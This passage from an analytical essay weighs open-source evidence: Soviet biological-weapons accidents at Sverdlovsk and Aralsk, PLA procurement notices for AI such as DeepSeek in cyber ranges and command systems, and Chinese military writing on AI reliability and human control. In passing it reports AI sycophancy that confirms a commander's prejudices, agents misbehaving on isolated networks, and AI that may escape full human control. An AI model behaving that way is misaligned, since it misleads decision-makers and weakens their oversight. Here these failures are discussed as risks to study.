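The leak is therefore almost certain, but the map doesn't show how it happened. The 1994 study left open what the compound had been doing and what had caused the release. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, too little to show whether the staff were making weapons or, as officials at the facility claimed, developing a vaccine.

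The usual explanation comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who moved to the United States. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), a technician at the plant removed a clogged filter and left a note asking for a replacement. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* retells this account. In the common version, the next shift ran the machines for several hours without a filter.

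Alibek's account of the accident is probably second-hand. Zilinskas, a specialist in biological weapons, pointed out that defectors had described only the supposedly civilian part of the program, and Compound 19 belonged to the Defence Ministry. Alibek also dates the accident to Friday 30 March, but the reservists did not arrive until Monday, so a leak on Friday would not have infected them. The filter may still have been real, but at least one detail changed before the account was published. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, outside experts have also challenged his story about an outbreak of tularemia at Stalingrad.

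Many later works repeat the filter story, but repetition in a journal or magazine adds almost no evidence for it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* presents it as fact, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* gives "missing air filters" as the cause. Sahl and colleagues attribute the story to local sources but cite Alibek's book and a 2012 history of the Soviet program. The history may draw on other witnesses, in which case the story has a second origin.

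The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* cites two Russian officials in support. Boris Yeltsin was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and later Russia's president. In 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". His statement supports the leak but doesn't mention a filter. According to the magazine, Andrei Mironyuk, head of the military district's Special Department, testified in 2008 that there had been a "chemical" accident. As summarized, his testimony is evidence of some kind of accident.

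The physical evidence fits a filter left off for a few hours, but it fits a torn seal or a botched test equally well. A filter fault probably caused the leak, with a likelihood of perhaps 65%. That figure is itself uncertain, because the account of the missing filter has only one clear source, who probably wasn't there.

How the spores escaped matters for judging the plant's safety practice. If Alibek is right, the plant had proper containment equipment but a weak handover between shifts. If the spores came from a test chamber, the equipment may have been poor.

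Outsiders can be surer about what happened after the leak. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days later. By then, at least 45 patients had entered hospital, according to the Soviet physicians' daily figures, and at least 14 people had died, according to the case list in the 1994 study. Medical teams then disinfected kitchens and tested meat. Whatever happened to the filter, either nobody at Compound 19 noticed that spores had escaped, which would be a failure of monitoring, or nobody who knew told the doctors treating the victims, which would be a failure of incident reporting. The dead included five residents of Compound 19.

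### Aralsk, where the evidence never settled

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and killed three people. The Soviet government did not report it abroad. In early 2002 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, obtained an official Soviet report on the outbreak through its office in Almaty. Tucker and Zilinskas announced in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (2002) that the outbreak "may have originated" in an open-air weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island.

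The Soviet report blamed natural causes. Alan Zelicoff, whom the institute commissioned to analyse the report, also interviewed survivors, including the first patient, a fisheries biologist. He argued that airborne smallpox from the island had infected her. Relias Media's *Fear of airborne smallpox is behind push to vaccinate* found "elements of speculation" in his analysis.

His best support came from Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had defended the tainted-meat explanation. RFE/RL reported that in late 2001 he told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test had killed people in Aralsk after a research boat came within 15 kilometres of the island. He had little to gain from admitting this, which makes it stronger evidence than his earlier denial. But he gave no year, and his memory can't be checked against tissue samples or a map of dozens of victims, as it could be for Sverdlovsk.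 A weapons test is a plausible explanation for Aralsk, but the evidence is much weaker than for the leak at Sverdlovsk.

The Soviet report's explanation could be false even though the report was secret and never meant for foreigners. Whoever wrote the report may not have known about the tests, or may have thought it unwise to mention them even in a secret document.

### When publication is part of the denial

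The 1980 medical article gave no case count, dates or addresses to support its conclusion, so readers could not check it as they could the Soviet papers on contaminated deer and lakes. Similarly, when a military journal blames an AI failure on an operator's mistake, readers can check that explanation if the paper includes times, system logs and the number of similar runs. Without such details, the explanation deserves little more weight than a press statement.

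Physical evidence deserves more weight than such a paper because the people writing the denial had much less control over it. Whatever they published about sausages and bone meal, they could not change the wind direction on 2 April, which the team found in records from an archive in Boulder, Colorado. The government did hide the victims' addresses, which became available only after it fell.

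## Reading Chinese military purchasing records

Like the weather records that helped settle the Sverdlovsk case, PLA purchasing records have some value as evidence because they were not written to persuade foreigners. A PLA unit that posts a request for drone software is writing to potential suppliers, and if it misdescribes its needs, it will get the wrong software. The PLA chooses which requests to publish and may blur the details, but it has little reason to invent a purchase.

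### From request to award

One purchase can produce several notices. The first may be a public disclosure of procurement intent (采购意向公开), which tells companies that a purchase is coming. The buyer invites offers by posting a procurement announcement (采购公告), an open tender (公开招标) or a request for quotations (询价). Probasco and colleagues group all four as "requests for proposal". Once the buyer has chosen, a winning bid announcement (中标公示) names the supplier. If the buyer considers only one company, it posts a sole-source announcement (单一来源采购公告) instead.

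A request describes what the unit wants, sometimes with quantities, performance figures and a deadline, so it is the place to look for the standard a product must meet. An award notice is better for identifying who does the work. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. Each names the product and the winner, about three-quarters give a price, and most list up to three of the companies that bid. Neither study covers later records, such as trial reports or certificates of acceptance.

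Ideally an analyst would match each request to its award, then look for a later purchase that repairs or extends the product, but the published figures don't allow this. The study of requests covers more than 9,000 documents, over three times as many as the study of awards for the same two years. Some projects presumably ended without a winner, and one purchase can produce both an intent notice and a tender. The award study also lacks a batch of notices from January to April 2023. If a request has no matching award, the PLA may have dropped the project, or the award notice may be missing from the data.

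### Sorting thousands of documents from millions

According to Cheung and Lau, the PLA's purchasing platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, covering everything an army buys. The Georgetown researchers first selected notices containing any of several hundred Chinese terms linked to AI. For the award notices, they then searched the titles for a second list of terms and separately asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, whether each purchase was related to AI. If the two methods agreed, the researchers accepted the result; otherwise, a person decided. The same model extracted winners and prices from the awards and translated the requests into English. The researchers checked samples of its output and consulted the original Chinese for the requests they analysed.

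The filter accepts anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, including hardware and data collection, and its list of title keywords includes ordinary words such as "data", "server" and "simulation". An "AI-related" purchase can therefore be a rack of computers. One of the biggest PLA contracts in Cheung and Lau's account of DeepSeek purchases, for example, went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi whose defence contracts were all for AI hardware.

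Comparing studies from different years is unsafe because they filter records differently. CSET's older study of 2020 found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 purchasing records, or roughly 0.5%. If the platform had carried 25,000 notices a day throughout 2023 and 2024, the total would be about 18 million, and the two newer collections together would make up less than 0.1% of it. AI's share of PLA purchasing surely did not fall by more than four-fifths while Xi was urging the armed forces to adopt it. The studies drew on different pools of documents and counted different things. Comparisons within one collection are safer. Between May and December, award notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%.

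Translation causes a subtler problem. Probasco and colleagues warn that 目标检测, which appears in several space-related requests, can mean finding a target to shoot at or merely detecting an object. The second half of the phrase, 检测, can also mislead anyone looking for safety work, because it means "detection" but is also an everyday word for testing and inspection. A machine translation could turn a target detector into a target test, or turn a testing laboratory into a detection laboratory that is easily missed among thousands of detectors.

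### What the PLA has been buying

Most of the purchases are small. The 2,090 award notices with prices average about $256,000 and add up to $535.5 million, while total military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. Of the 3,789 organizations listed as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract, but 25 of those winners took 23% of the contracts. State-owned firms' contracts averaged about $747,000, more than four times the average for private companies or for universities and institutes.

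In an April 2026 Emerging Technology Observatory post, the same Georgetown researchers announced a forthcoming study of the PLA's purchases of large language models. The study did not appear to be out by late November. According to the post, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model in August 2025 for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and comparing images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of documents that called for DeepSeek-based tools in about six months of 2025, and private companies won most of the contracts.

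A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China includes more recent notices. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the earliest, from October 2024, was for models from the Chinese developer Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

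A notice dated 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions. The buyer's willingness to accept either model is only slight evidence that nobody had tested them for that job. A buyer who had tried both on clinical cases would probably have preferred one. But the unit may have planned to run its trials after delivery, or it may have named two models so that more companies could bid.

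Two of the quoted notices may belong to one purchase. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui Province for a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attack and defence. The unit wanted DeepSeek integrated into the range, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS describes a notice for a cyber range with DeepSeek and the same two phrases, dated 10 July, but doesn't give the year. The July notice could be a later stage of the Anhui purchase or a repeat after a failed tender, or two units may have copied a vendor's description. Until someone compares the originals, it is safer to count them as one purchase.

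### Signs of testing in a tender

None of these studies aimed to measure safety practice. A researcher who wanted to measure it would need to use different search terms and read each result, because almost every useful term also turns up irrelevant purchases.

| What to look for | Chinese search terms | What it would show | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 试验场, 靶场 | Somewhere to run trials | Cyber ranges for practising attacks |
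| Evaluation software or data | 测评, 评估 | A way to measure performance | Tools that assess bomb damage |
| Acceptance criteria | 验收 | What a product must do before the buyer accepts it | Routine clauses about delivery |
| Reliability threshold | 可靠性, 误报率 | How much failure the buyer will tolerate | Figures copied from a brochure |
| Independent assessor | 第三方测评 | Someone other than the seller judges the product | An institute with the same parent company |
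| Adversarial testing | 对抗测试 | Trials against deliberate interference | Simulated enemies for training |

The Georgetown studies mention several purchases that come close to these. In November 2023 Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Rainbow UAV Technology, which makes military drones, won a contract to develop a "Performance Verification Index System and Model" for a sensing payload on its Rainbow-4 drone. A PLA buyer that wanted software to spot deepfakes (synthetic or altered images and video) asked in one request for four detection models and three benchmark datasets, the standard test sets for scoring such models.

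Each of these purchases makes it more likely that some testing takes place. But the university verifies the algorithm it designs, and the deepfake contractor supplies both the test and the systems being tested. Rainbow may also be testing its own product, unless another firm made the payload. The purchases therefore suggest testing by developers alone more than testing by an outside institute. They don't rule out a later trial by someone else, and a buyer could reuse the three benchmarks to compare other companies' products. The Chinese title of the Rainbow contract uses 效能, which usually means effectiveness in doing a job. A sensor could score well on an effectiveness index and still fail dangerously when an enemy jams it.

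Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for a "Deep Reinforcement Learning Uncertainty Analysis Module and Verification Environment". Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and uncertainty analysis estimates how far to trust its choices. McFaul and colleagues think the purchase was probably meant to help assess how robust certain systems are. It is the closest to safety research of the awards they describe, because the buyer wanted to know when a trained system becomes unreliable. It could also be an academic tool that no weapons office uses.

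Tsinghua University's contract for "AI Adversarial Virtual Target Generation Software for UAVs" is harder to classify. The study suggests it may help stress-test drones' targeting. But the Chinese word translated as "adversarial", 对抗, also means confrontation or combat. The software might make deceptive images to reveal when a drone misidentifies a target, or it might only supply mock enemies for a simulator.

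Some requests set numerical thresholds. One or more buyers of surveillance cameras wanted an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and up to 97% accuracy in identifying a face turned 60 degrees to the side. The accuracy figure is easy to check, since photographs of 300 people would measure it to within about two percentage points. The error rate is much harder to check, because a tester needs about 30 million trials without an error to be 95% confident that it is below one in 10 million. If the rate refers to false matches, a stored collection of about 7,750 different faces would yield that many pairs, though overlapping pairs are not truly independent trials. A unit could run that test on a computer, but it could equally have copied the number from a manufacturer's data sheet. The threshold would be better evidence of testing if the request also included the unit's method for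 measuring the rate.

Other requests mention tests that have little to do with whether an AI system is safe. One buyer wanted AI to stress-test encryption methods, including one that the Japanese government used until 2013. The aim may have been to read old intercepted messages. Another buyer wanted to test encryption against quantum computers. Some requests covered the "development, installation, and testing" of deepfake generators, where testing probably means checking that the equipment runs. The quality check in the July medical notice applies to the records that the model helps write.

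False alarms like these weaken a positive result. In the hypothetical example about independent testing, finding one tender raised the estimate from 50% to 89% because only 5% of searches would turn up something misleading. If an analyst counted keyword matches without reading them, that figure might be 20%, and the same tender would raise the estimate only to 67%.

The most interesting item on containment is a request for comments issued in May. According to IANS, it required four families of models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, to work entirely on an internal military network without internet access, where staff would use them to write software and build AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks. Isolation makes it harder for a misbehaving agent to reach outside computers, which probably limits how far an accident could spread. But almost any army would insist on isolation to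 protect its secrets, so the requirement is weak evidence of a safety policy. It also does not address what an agent could damage inside the network.

There is even less evidence on human control. Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 for a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". The title shows that a person has some part in the system, but not whether that person can overrule it. McFaul and colleagues searched for "human in the loop" (人在回路), "explainability" and "adversarial training", but only to identify AI purchases. They give no counts for these terms, though anyone who has the documents could count them quickly.

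### Do short deadlines mean carelessness?

Many PLA requests set deadlines of three to six months, which is too short to develop and thoroughly test a new targeting system. Probasco and colleagues take these deadlines as a sign of prototyping by a buyer that is "eager to understand what works or fails". The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes an article by the same researchers in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that the short timelines allow quick and fairly cheap testing. The researchers even treat this speed as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing, so they plainly don't take it as a sign that the PLA is neglecting proper trials.

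Their reading is better for most of the small contracts. The deadline normally covers the work from signature to delivery, and the buyer can start trials once a prototype is delivered. A few award titles identify the product as experimental. Beijing University of Technology won a contract for a "Proof-of-Concept Prototype" that helps swarms navigate, and Tsinghua won one for a "Prototype System" to model the behaviour of cooperating agents.

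But not every request is for a prototype. One request for a security system specified over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses, far too many for an experiment. A short deadline would be unremarkable there too, because the equipment is already on the market. It would be worrying for new software that a unit will start using as soon as it arrives.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of careful buyers and 80% of careless ones would set a short deadline for a prototype. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, so seeing such a deadline raises a 50% estimate of carelessness to 53%. If 10% of careful buyers and 40% of careless ones would set a short deadline for new software going straight into service, the ratio is 4 and the same estimate rises to 80%. An analyst can therefore infer little from a short deadline without knowing which of these the unit is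 buying. Clues include the quantity, the word "prototype" (样机), the price, and any mention of a network or unit that will use the product on delivery.

Experimenting can be risky. A unit might connect a three-month prototype to a live command network to test it, or keep using the prototype and never buy the finished version. The requests do not show how often either happens. A second request for the same product, with tighter requirements, would be a good sign that someone tried the first version and learned from it.

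Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. Probasco and colleagues see this as a barrier to innovative newcomers, and note that it can't be universal because the PLA asks for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. But this is weak evidence of an exception, because DeepSeek's weights are free to download and another company can bid to install them, as the firms in Cheung and Lau's account did. The rule may screen out some unreliable suppliers, but the installer's age doesn't show whether the model is any good. If the installer assumes that DeepSeek tested the model, and the unit assumes that the installer did, it's possible that nobody has tested it for military work.

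### What never reaches the public notices

Neither Georgetown dataset includes classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, where a failure would do the most harm. Their first study of the requests also largely left out robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites, and AI for engineering and training, which they plan to cover in later papers. Many of the trials an outsider might see, such as test flights of an autonomous drone, would fall in those categories. The scarcity of test ranges in the published examples is therefore weak evidence about the PLA's testing.

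Public notices may also become scarcer as a system matures. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on an open contract can win follow-on work through sole-source, invitation-only or non-public contracts. If the first prototype comes from a public tender and the trials before it enters service come under a secret contract, outsiders will see the hurried early stage but not whether the later one was careful or hurried. Trials that the PLA runs at its own bases with its own staff may need no new purchase.

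Notices are edited before publication. Several award titles refer to "a certain type" (某型) of drone or "a certain" (某) system, and the title of the Tsinghua contract has "XX" in place of a word or number. Buyers often release the full tender file only to companies that register for it, so acceptance terms may be in an attachment that foreign readers never see.

The reports select further from these records because they were written to answer other questions. The Emerging Technology Observatory post appeared two days before a congressional committee was to discuss limits on chip exports, and it uses the notices to argue that American chips help the PLA. The House committees were investigating the risks of Chinese models in American companies. A tender for a routine acceptance test would not have helped either argument. The Georgetown researchers also chose not to count requests by technique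 or task, since many are vague and others cover several tasks at once. That was sensible, but it means readers can't work out what share of all the requests were for testing from the few examples the researchers mention.

Nobody outside the research group can easily check the examples, since the original notices are offline. Because the material is sensitive, Probasco and colleagues cite no individual documents, though they invite readers to contact them with questions. Reuters also could not verify everything in the tenders it reviewed in 2025. The House report has a classified annex, so some of the committees' evidence is secret.

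The PLA may have withdrawn the notices because of foreign attention, or the platform may routinely remove old ones. Either would happen whether or not the buyers test their AI, so the disappearance is not evidence of carelessness. Foreigners have still obtained newer notices, including one from January 2026 that the House committees quoted. But if the PLA now knows that foreigners read its requests, units may describe their needs more vaguely. A drop in test-related wording after 2025 could then reflect that caution rather than a change in testing.

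The researchers could still use their saved copies to count how many requests state how the buyer will decide whether the product works, which nobody seems to have done. Each request needs only a yes or no, so this is easier than sorting requests by military task. If 12 of 400 randomly chosen requests stated a test method, the share in the whole collection would probably be between about 2% and 5%. To judge whether that is low, the researchers would have to do the same count on small prototype contracts from a military whose testing is better documented.

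## Reading Chinese military writings on AI reliability and human control

Purchasing notices show what PLA units want, but rarely what officers think of the AI they get. Officers, engineers and academics write at length about military AI, including whether it can be trusted in war and who should make the final decision. Only some of these texts are binding on the armed forces, though a foreign newspaper may report any of them as the view of "China's military". An analyst should first ask who approved a text and who has to obey it.

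### Which texts carry authority

| Kind of text | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations and doctrine | Disciplinary regulations of late 2025 | What units must do, or must stop doing |
| Teaching texts of the academies | *Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 edition | What officers learn |
| The PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily* | Essays on AI and commanders | What the leadership lets the troops read |
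| Academic journals | *National Defense Technology*, *China Military Science* | What specialists argue about |
| Individual opinion | Interviews, social media posts | What one person thinks, or finds it useful to say |

The PLA has published almost no official doctrine on AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET report by Sam Bresnick, notes that the PLA had released no official guidance on "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war fought with AI and related technologies. Such guidance may exist in secret. The PLA issued an outline for joint operations in 2020 but has not published the text.

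This gap can lead readers to treat less authoritative texts as doctrine. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, a decisive doctrinal turn. Yet a year after the textbook appeared, *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) reported that the PLA had not yet adopted even a definition of intelligentization. A textbook is good evidence of what the university teaches, but no commander faces punishment for departing from it.

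*PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out that nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization. But authorization to print an essay does not make it policy. An unsigned editorial normally gives the leadership's view, while many of the articles on AI are signed essays by brigade officers and academics.

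The same person may write at several levels. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University co-wrote an influential 2016 journal article on what AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meant for warfare. In January 2025 *PLA Daily* printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and a Hu Xiaofeng who may be the same man. If one author makes the same argument in a journal, a newspaper and a textbook, it is still one person's opinion.

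### Settled positions and open debates

A position is probably settled when texts at several levels, from different institutions, repeat it for years and nobody contradicts it in print. By that test, the commander's final authority over AI is settled as a public position. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles that explicitly gave the final decision or responsibility to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that rise reflects more writing about AI, since articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesman took a similar position in March 2026.

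A single officially approved position would be enough to produce all 153 articles, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Lim reads them as a sign of institutional commitment and makes no claim about whether they are sincere.

Chinese military writers have not settled how much AI may do before a commander decides. Сизов (2026), *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian news report, describes two articles from the same issue of *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. The other, by scholars from his university and NUDT, proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders to form their plans.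 The difference may be one of emphasis, but it would be less likely if doctrine were settled. Zhu's rank makes his article worth reading closely, though a journal article is not doctrine.

Authors also reveal a debate when they argue against unnamed opponents. If an officer attacks the idea that AI will soon run battles, someone in his circle probably believes it.

Translation can also make a rule look like advice. In Chinese legal drafting, 应当 means "shall" and creates a duty, while in an essay it usually means "should". A translator who writes "should" in both cases hides the duty from the reader.

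### What Chinese experts complained about in 2020–22

Bresnick searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired terms for AI with "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". He collected the results on 30 March 2023, just before foreign access was cut. He read 130 relevant articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI.

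Twenty of the 59 papers came from the PLA or its universities and academies, 16 from the defence industry, and 12 from academics at universities outside the PLA. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defence links, and one came from researchers at ministries. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. The most common affiliation was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT).

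The authors doubted that current AI was trustworthy. Bresnick most often illustrates their complaint that nobody can explain why a neural network reached its answer, which some thought dangerous in nuclear command or early warning. Others worried that enemies could fool image recognition with doctored inputs, or that AI weapons might hit civilians and friendly troops or escalate a war. A few feared that people might not be able to control AI systems fully. These authors understood the problems that safety practice is meant to address.

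Chinese military writers said that standardization of intelligent weapons was at an early stage and that developers of unmanned vessels lacked robust standards. One article described development in "scattered and chaotic conditions". The writers also pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that there was no good way to measure how intelligent a system is. They asked for standard datasets to test AI-enabled missiles, dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, and trials of individual components before linking them into a swarm.

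The finding on testing is weaker than it first appears. By Bresnick's own account, the articles give more detail on how to build a testing system than on what is wrong with the existing one. He reasonably counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, but engineers in a well-run testing program also ask for better datasets. And no military, the PLA included, can test autonomous weapons in every scenario.

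*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study hosted by Lancaster University, covers 140 CNKI articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "military" and "intelligent" in the title. It found that they overwhelmingly urged China to embrace AI quickly. The study also reports that some Chinese scholars consider military AI "necessary" despite worries about safety and reliability, but it cites only one article for this, from 2020, so it doesn't show that most scholars hold this view.

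Li Hao and Du Yanbo gave a rare warning in 2022 that adopting AI hastily, based on a vague idea of its prospects, could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

The two studies are compatible, because an engineer may list a system's faults to explain what the state should fund next. The Chinese authors in Bresnick's study also generally favoured developing military AI. Writers in this literature usually treat obstacles as problems to overcome, and few treat them as reasons to wait. However, the studies are not independent. They used the same database for overlapping years, and both cite *Military Digest* and *National Defense Technology*, so some articles are probably in both.

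### What changed by 2026

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The shortage of realistic data, which the writers Bresnick studied had also complained about, was still a major concern. Newer worries included chatbots that invent facts, false signals designed to deceive AI, and mistakes that users overlook because no human would make them. Writers of the newer articles also wanted better training for the officers who must act on AI's suggestions. Scholars at a PLA army research institute had developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable the PLA's AI systems are, which is a step towards testing them.

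Wang and colleagues found little about uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation, though writers in Bresnick's set had discussed both. The difference may come entirely from the change in sources, so it doesn't show that the PLA had stopped worrying. Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", terms that writers on escalation use. Wang and colleagues mostly read engineering journals, often only the abstracts, and their list of 16 journals includes none of the seven that appear most often in Bresnick's set.

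Wang and colleagues also suggest that PLA researchers may be silent because they lack interest, discuss these risks only in classified journals, or leave them to civilians. The last explanation has some support. *PLA Watch*, by Morris, Gao and Cheng, lists a December 2025 article by scholars at two civilian universities on how AI weapons blur responsibility in war.

Missing standards still seem to be a problem. Wang and colleagues cite two articles, from 2019 and 2025, that propose standardizing measurement across systems. If writers were still proposing this six years later, the PLA has probably not fully done it, although the two articles may concern different equipment.

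In 2026 *PLA Daily* printed sharper criticism. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* describes a May article that faulted some units for limited trust in their systems and weak coordination between operators and machines. Some had locked new equipment away as "treasured assets". The article named no units and did not indicate how common the problem was. In June, according to the South China Morning Post, *PLA Daily* warned that AI sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, could confirm a commander's prejudices and hide alternatives.

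The most authoritative new text, the Central Military Commission's disciplinary regulations of late 2025, warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", according to Lim. The warning suggests that such falsification probably occurs. Lim worries that AI will learn from false reports, but the same habit could also corrupt testing. An officer who exaggerates his unit's readiness may also exaggerate how well its new drone performed in a trial.

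The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared in *PLA Daily* six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The new regulations alone could explain that rise, so it does not show that fabrication increased.

Together, these texts confirm the earlier doubts about trust and data and add doubts about the people who use the systems and report on them. They do little to show whether testing has improved since 2022.

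### Two readings of a complaint

When an engineer complains in a journal that AI weapons get too little testing, the complaint can be evidence that testing is poor. It can also be evidence of a professional culture in which people care about testing, know what good testing requires and may say so. Both can be true of the same institute. The complaint is fairly strong evidence that its author cares, because an indifferent engineer would be unlikely to write it. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the trials, since good testers also find things to complain about.

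The institute's later work would help show which reading is correct. A new test standard, or a repeat trial of a corrected system, would be good evidence that it now tests seriously. Finding neither would be much weaker evidence that it does not, because the institute may not publish such work.

The articles in Bresnick's set are now four to six years old, so there has been time for a response. A researcher could list the institutes behind the 59 articles, search their later papers, and check whether they bought test equipment.

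The May article in *PLA Daily* needs to be read the same way. Low trust could mean that soldiers don't understand a good system, or that they have seen a bad one fail. The author blamed the units and told commanders to use the equipment boldly. Several of Bresnick's authors thought that people distrust intelligent systems because nobody can properly verify them. A record of whether the units received trial results with the equipment would favour one explanation over the other.

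### Censors, careers and American sources

Censorship affects which complaints readers see. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove entire publications, so any criticism that remains was acceptable to somebody. The PLA has long accepted some kinds of criticism. Its leaders publicly scold officers for poor judgement and units for poor training, usually without naming anyone. Such scolding can be part of a leadership campaign, so it may reflect what leaders want to change more than what the writer observed.

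Lim found well over a hundred *PLA Daily* pieces that discuss AI and data integrity together, but none that connects the purges, which give officers a reason to lie, with the quality of the data that military AI needs. Lim notes that open sources cannot show whether writers missed the connection or knew they couldn't print it.

Like patent applicants, authors may have reasons to exaggerate weaknesses. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors lag well behind the best foreign ones, and he wanted the state to fund companies making the parts. He may be right, but his alliance's members would benefit from the funding. An institute that complains of missing test sites may hope to run one. A complaint deserves more weight when its author does not stand to gain from it and risks something by making it.

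Some complaints may describe American problems with AI rather than Chinese ones. Ninety of the 140 articles in the Lancaster study mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The articles describe American programs, adopt American terms and cite American setbacks. Bresnick observes that Chinese doubts about AI largely match the Pentagon's own. The technology has the same faults in both countries, which would produce similar doubts, but so would reading American reports. If a Chinese author's only source for the claim that AI is unreliable is an American document, the passage is almost equally likely to come from a careful institute or a careless one.

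Footnotes and local detail help identify borrowing from American sources. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper and is seldom digitized, which makes it hard for other units to use. They were in a position to know this and are unlikely to have copied it from an American report on AI. Recent American wars may increase such borrowing. Liu (2026) reports that in April a *PLA Daily* commentary cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster.

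### Human control by officers the leadership distrusts

On New Year's Eve 2024, an article in *PLA Daily* described the preferred model as "humans plan and AI executes", according to Daily Excelsior's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield, Chinese military warns its forces*. The Star's report on the same article, *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), adds that human operators typically make the final decision even in autonomous missile defence, to ensure accountability.

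This lets the PLA hold someone responsible without giving that person control. Under "humans plan and AI executes", a commander might approve a plan in the morning and be unable to halt it in the afternoon. The slogan does not rule this out, and neither do most of the assurances that Lim counted.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when the human is poorly prepared. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. This weakness makes AI attractive to the PLA, but an officer who can't judge a situation alone is unlikely to notice when an AI system has judged it wrongly.

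Simulation may make this worse. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) describes it turning to AI wargames and predictive models as a substitute for experience. Nouwens expects such simulations to train troops and supply data for a future AI "command brain". If the simulator misrepresents war, officers and the AI will learn the same mistakes, and an officer's agreement with the AI will give little assurance that it is right.

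According to Wang and colleagues, researchers have proposed two remedies: teaching officers about AI, and arranging the options it presents so that users can choose more easily. The second could help a tired officer see what matters, but it also gives considerable power to whoever designs the display. An officer shown only two bad plans is technically in control but cannot choose a good one. If the system is sycophantic, it may return the plan the officer already preferred.

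Analysts disagree about what the leadership wants from AI. In *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued that leaders who don't fully trust the chain of command may use AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim objects that *PLA Daily* consistently rejects letting AI replace commanders, and suggests that Xi is imposing the idea on an institution that opposes it. But Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper. If he had decided to replace commanders' judgement with AI, it would probably not contradict him 153 times in a year, unless its purpose was to reassure officers. More likely, the leadership wants officers to stay responsible while AI does more of the thinking.

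It also matters which human has control. A system could send its recommendations to Beijing as well as to the field commander, so that his superiors could see whenever he rejected one. A person would still make every decision, but the commander might not dare to overrule the system. During a purge, a mistake made by following it could do his career less harm than one made by overruling it.

*把握军事智能化发展时与势*, published in PLA Daily in October 2026, opens with Engels's remark that military technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will. Engels was writing about tactics, not machines that disobey, but the remark is still an odd choice after years of assurances about the commander's authority.

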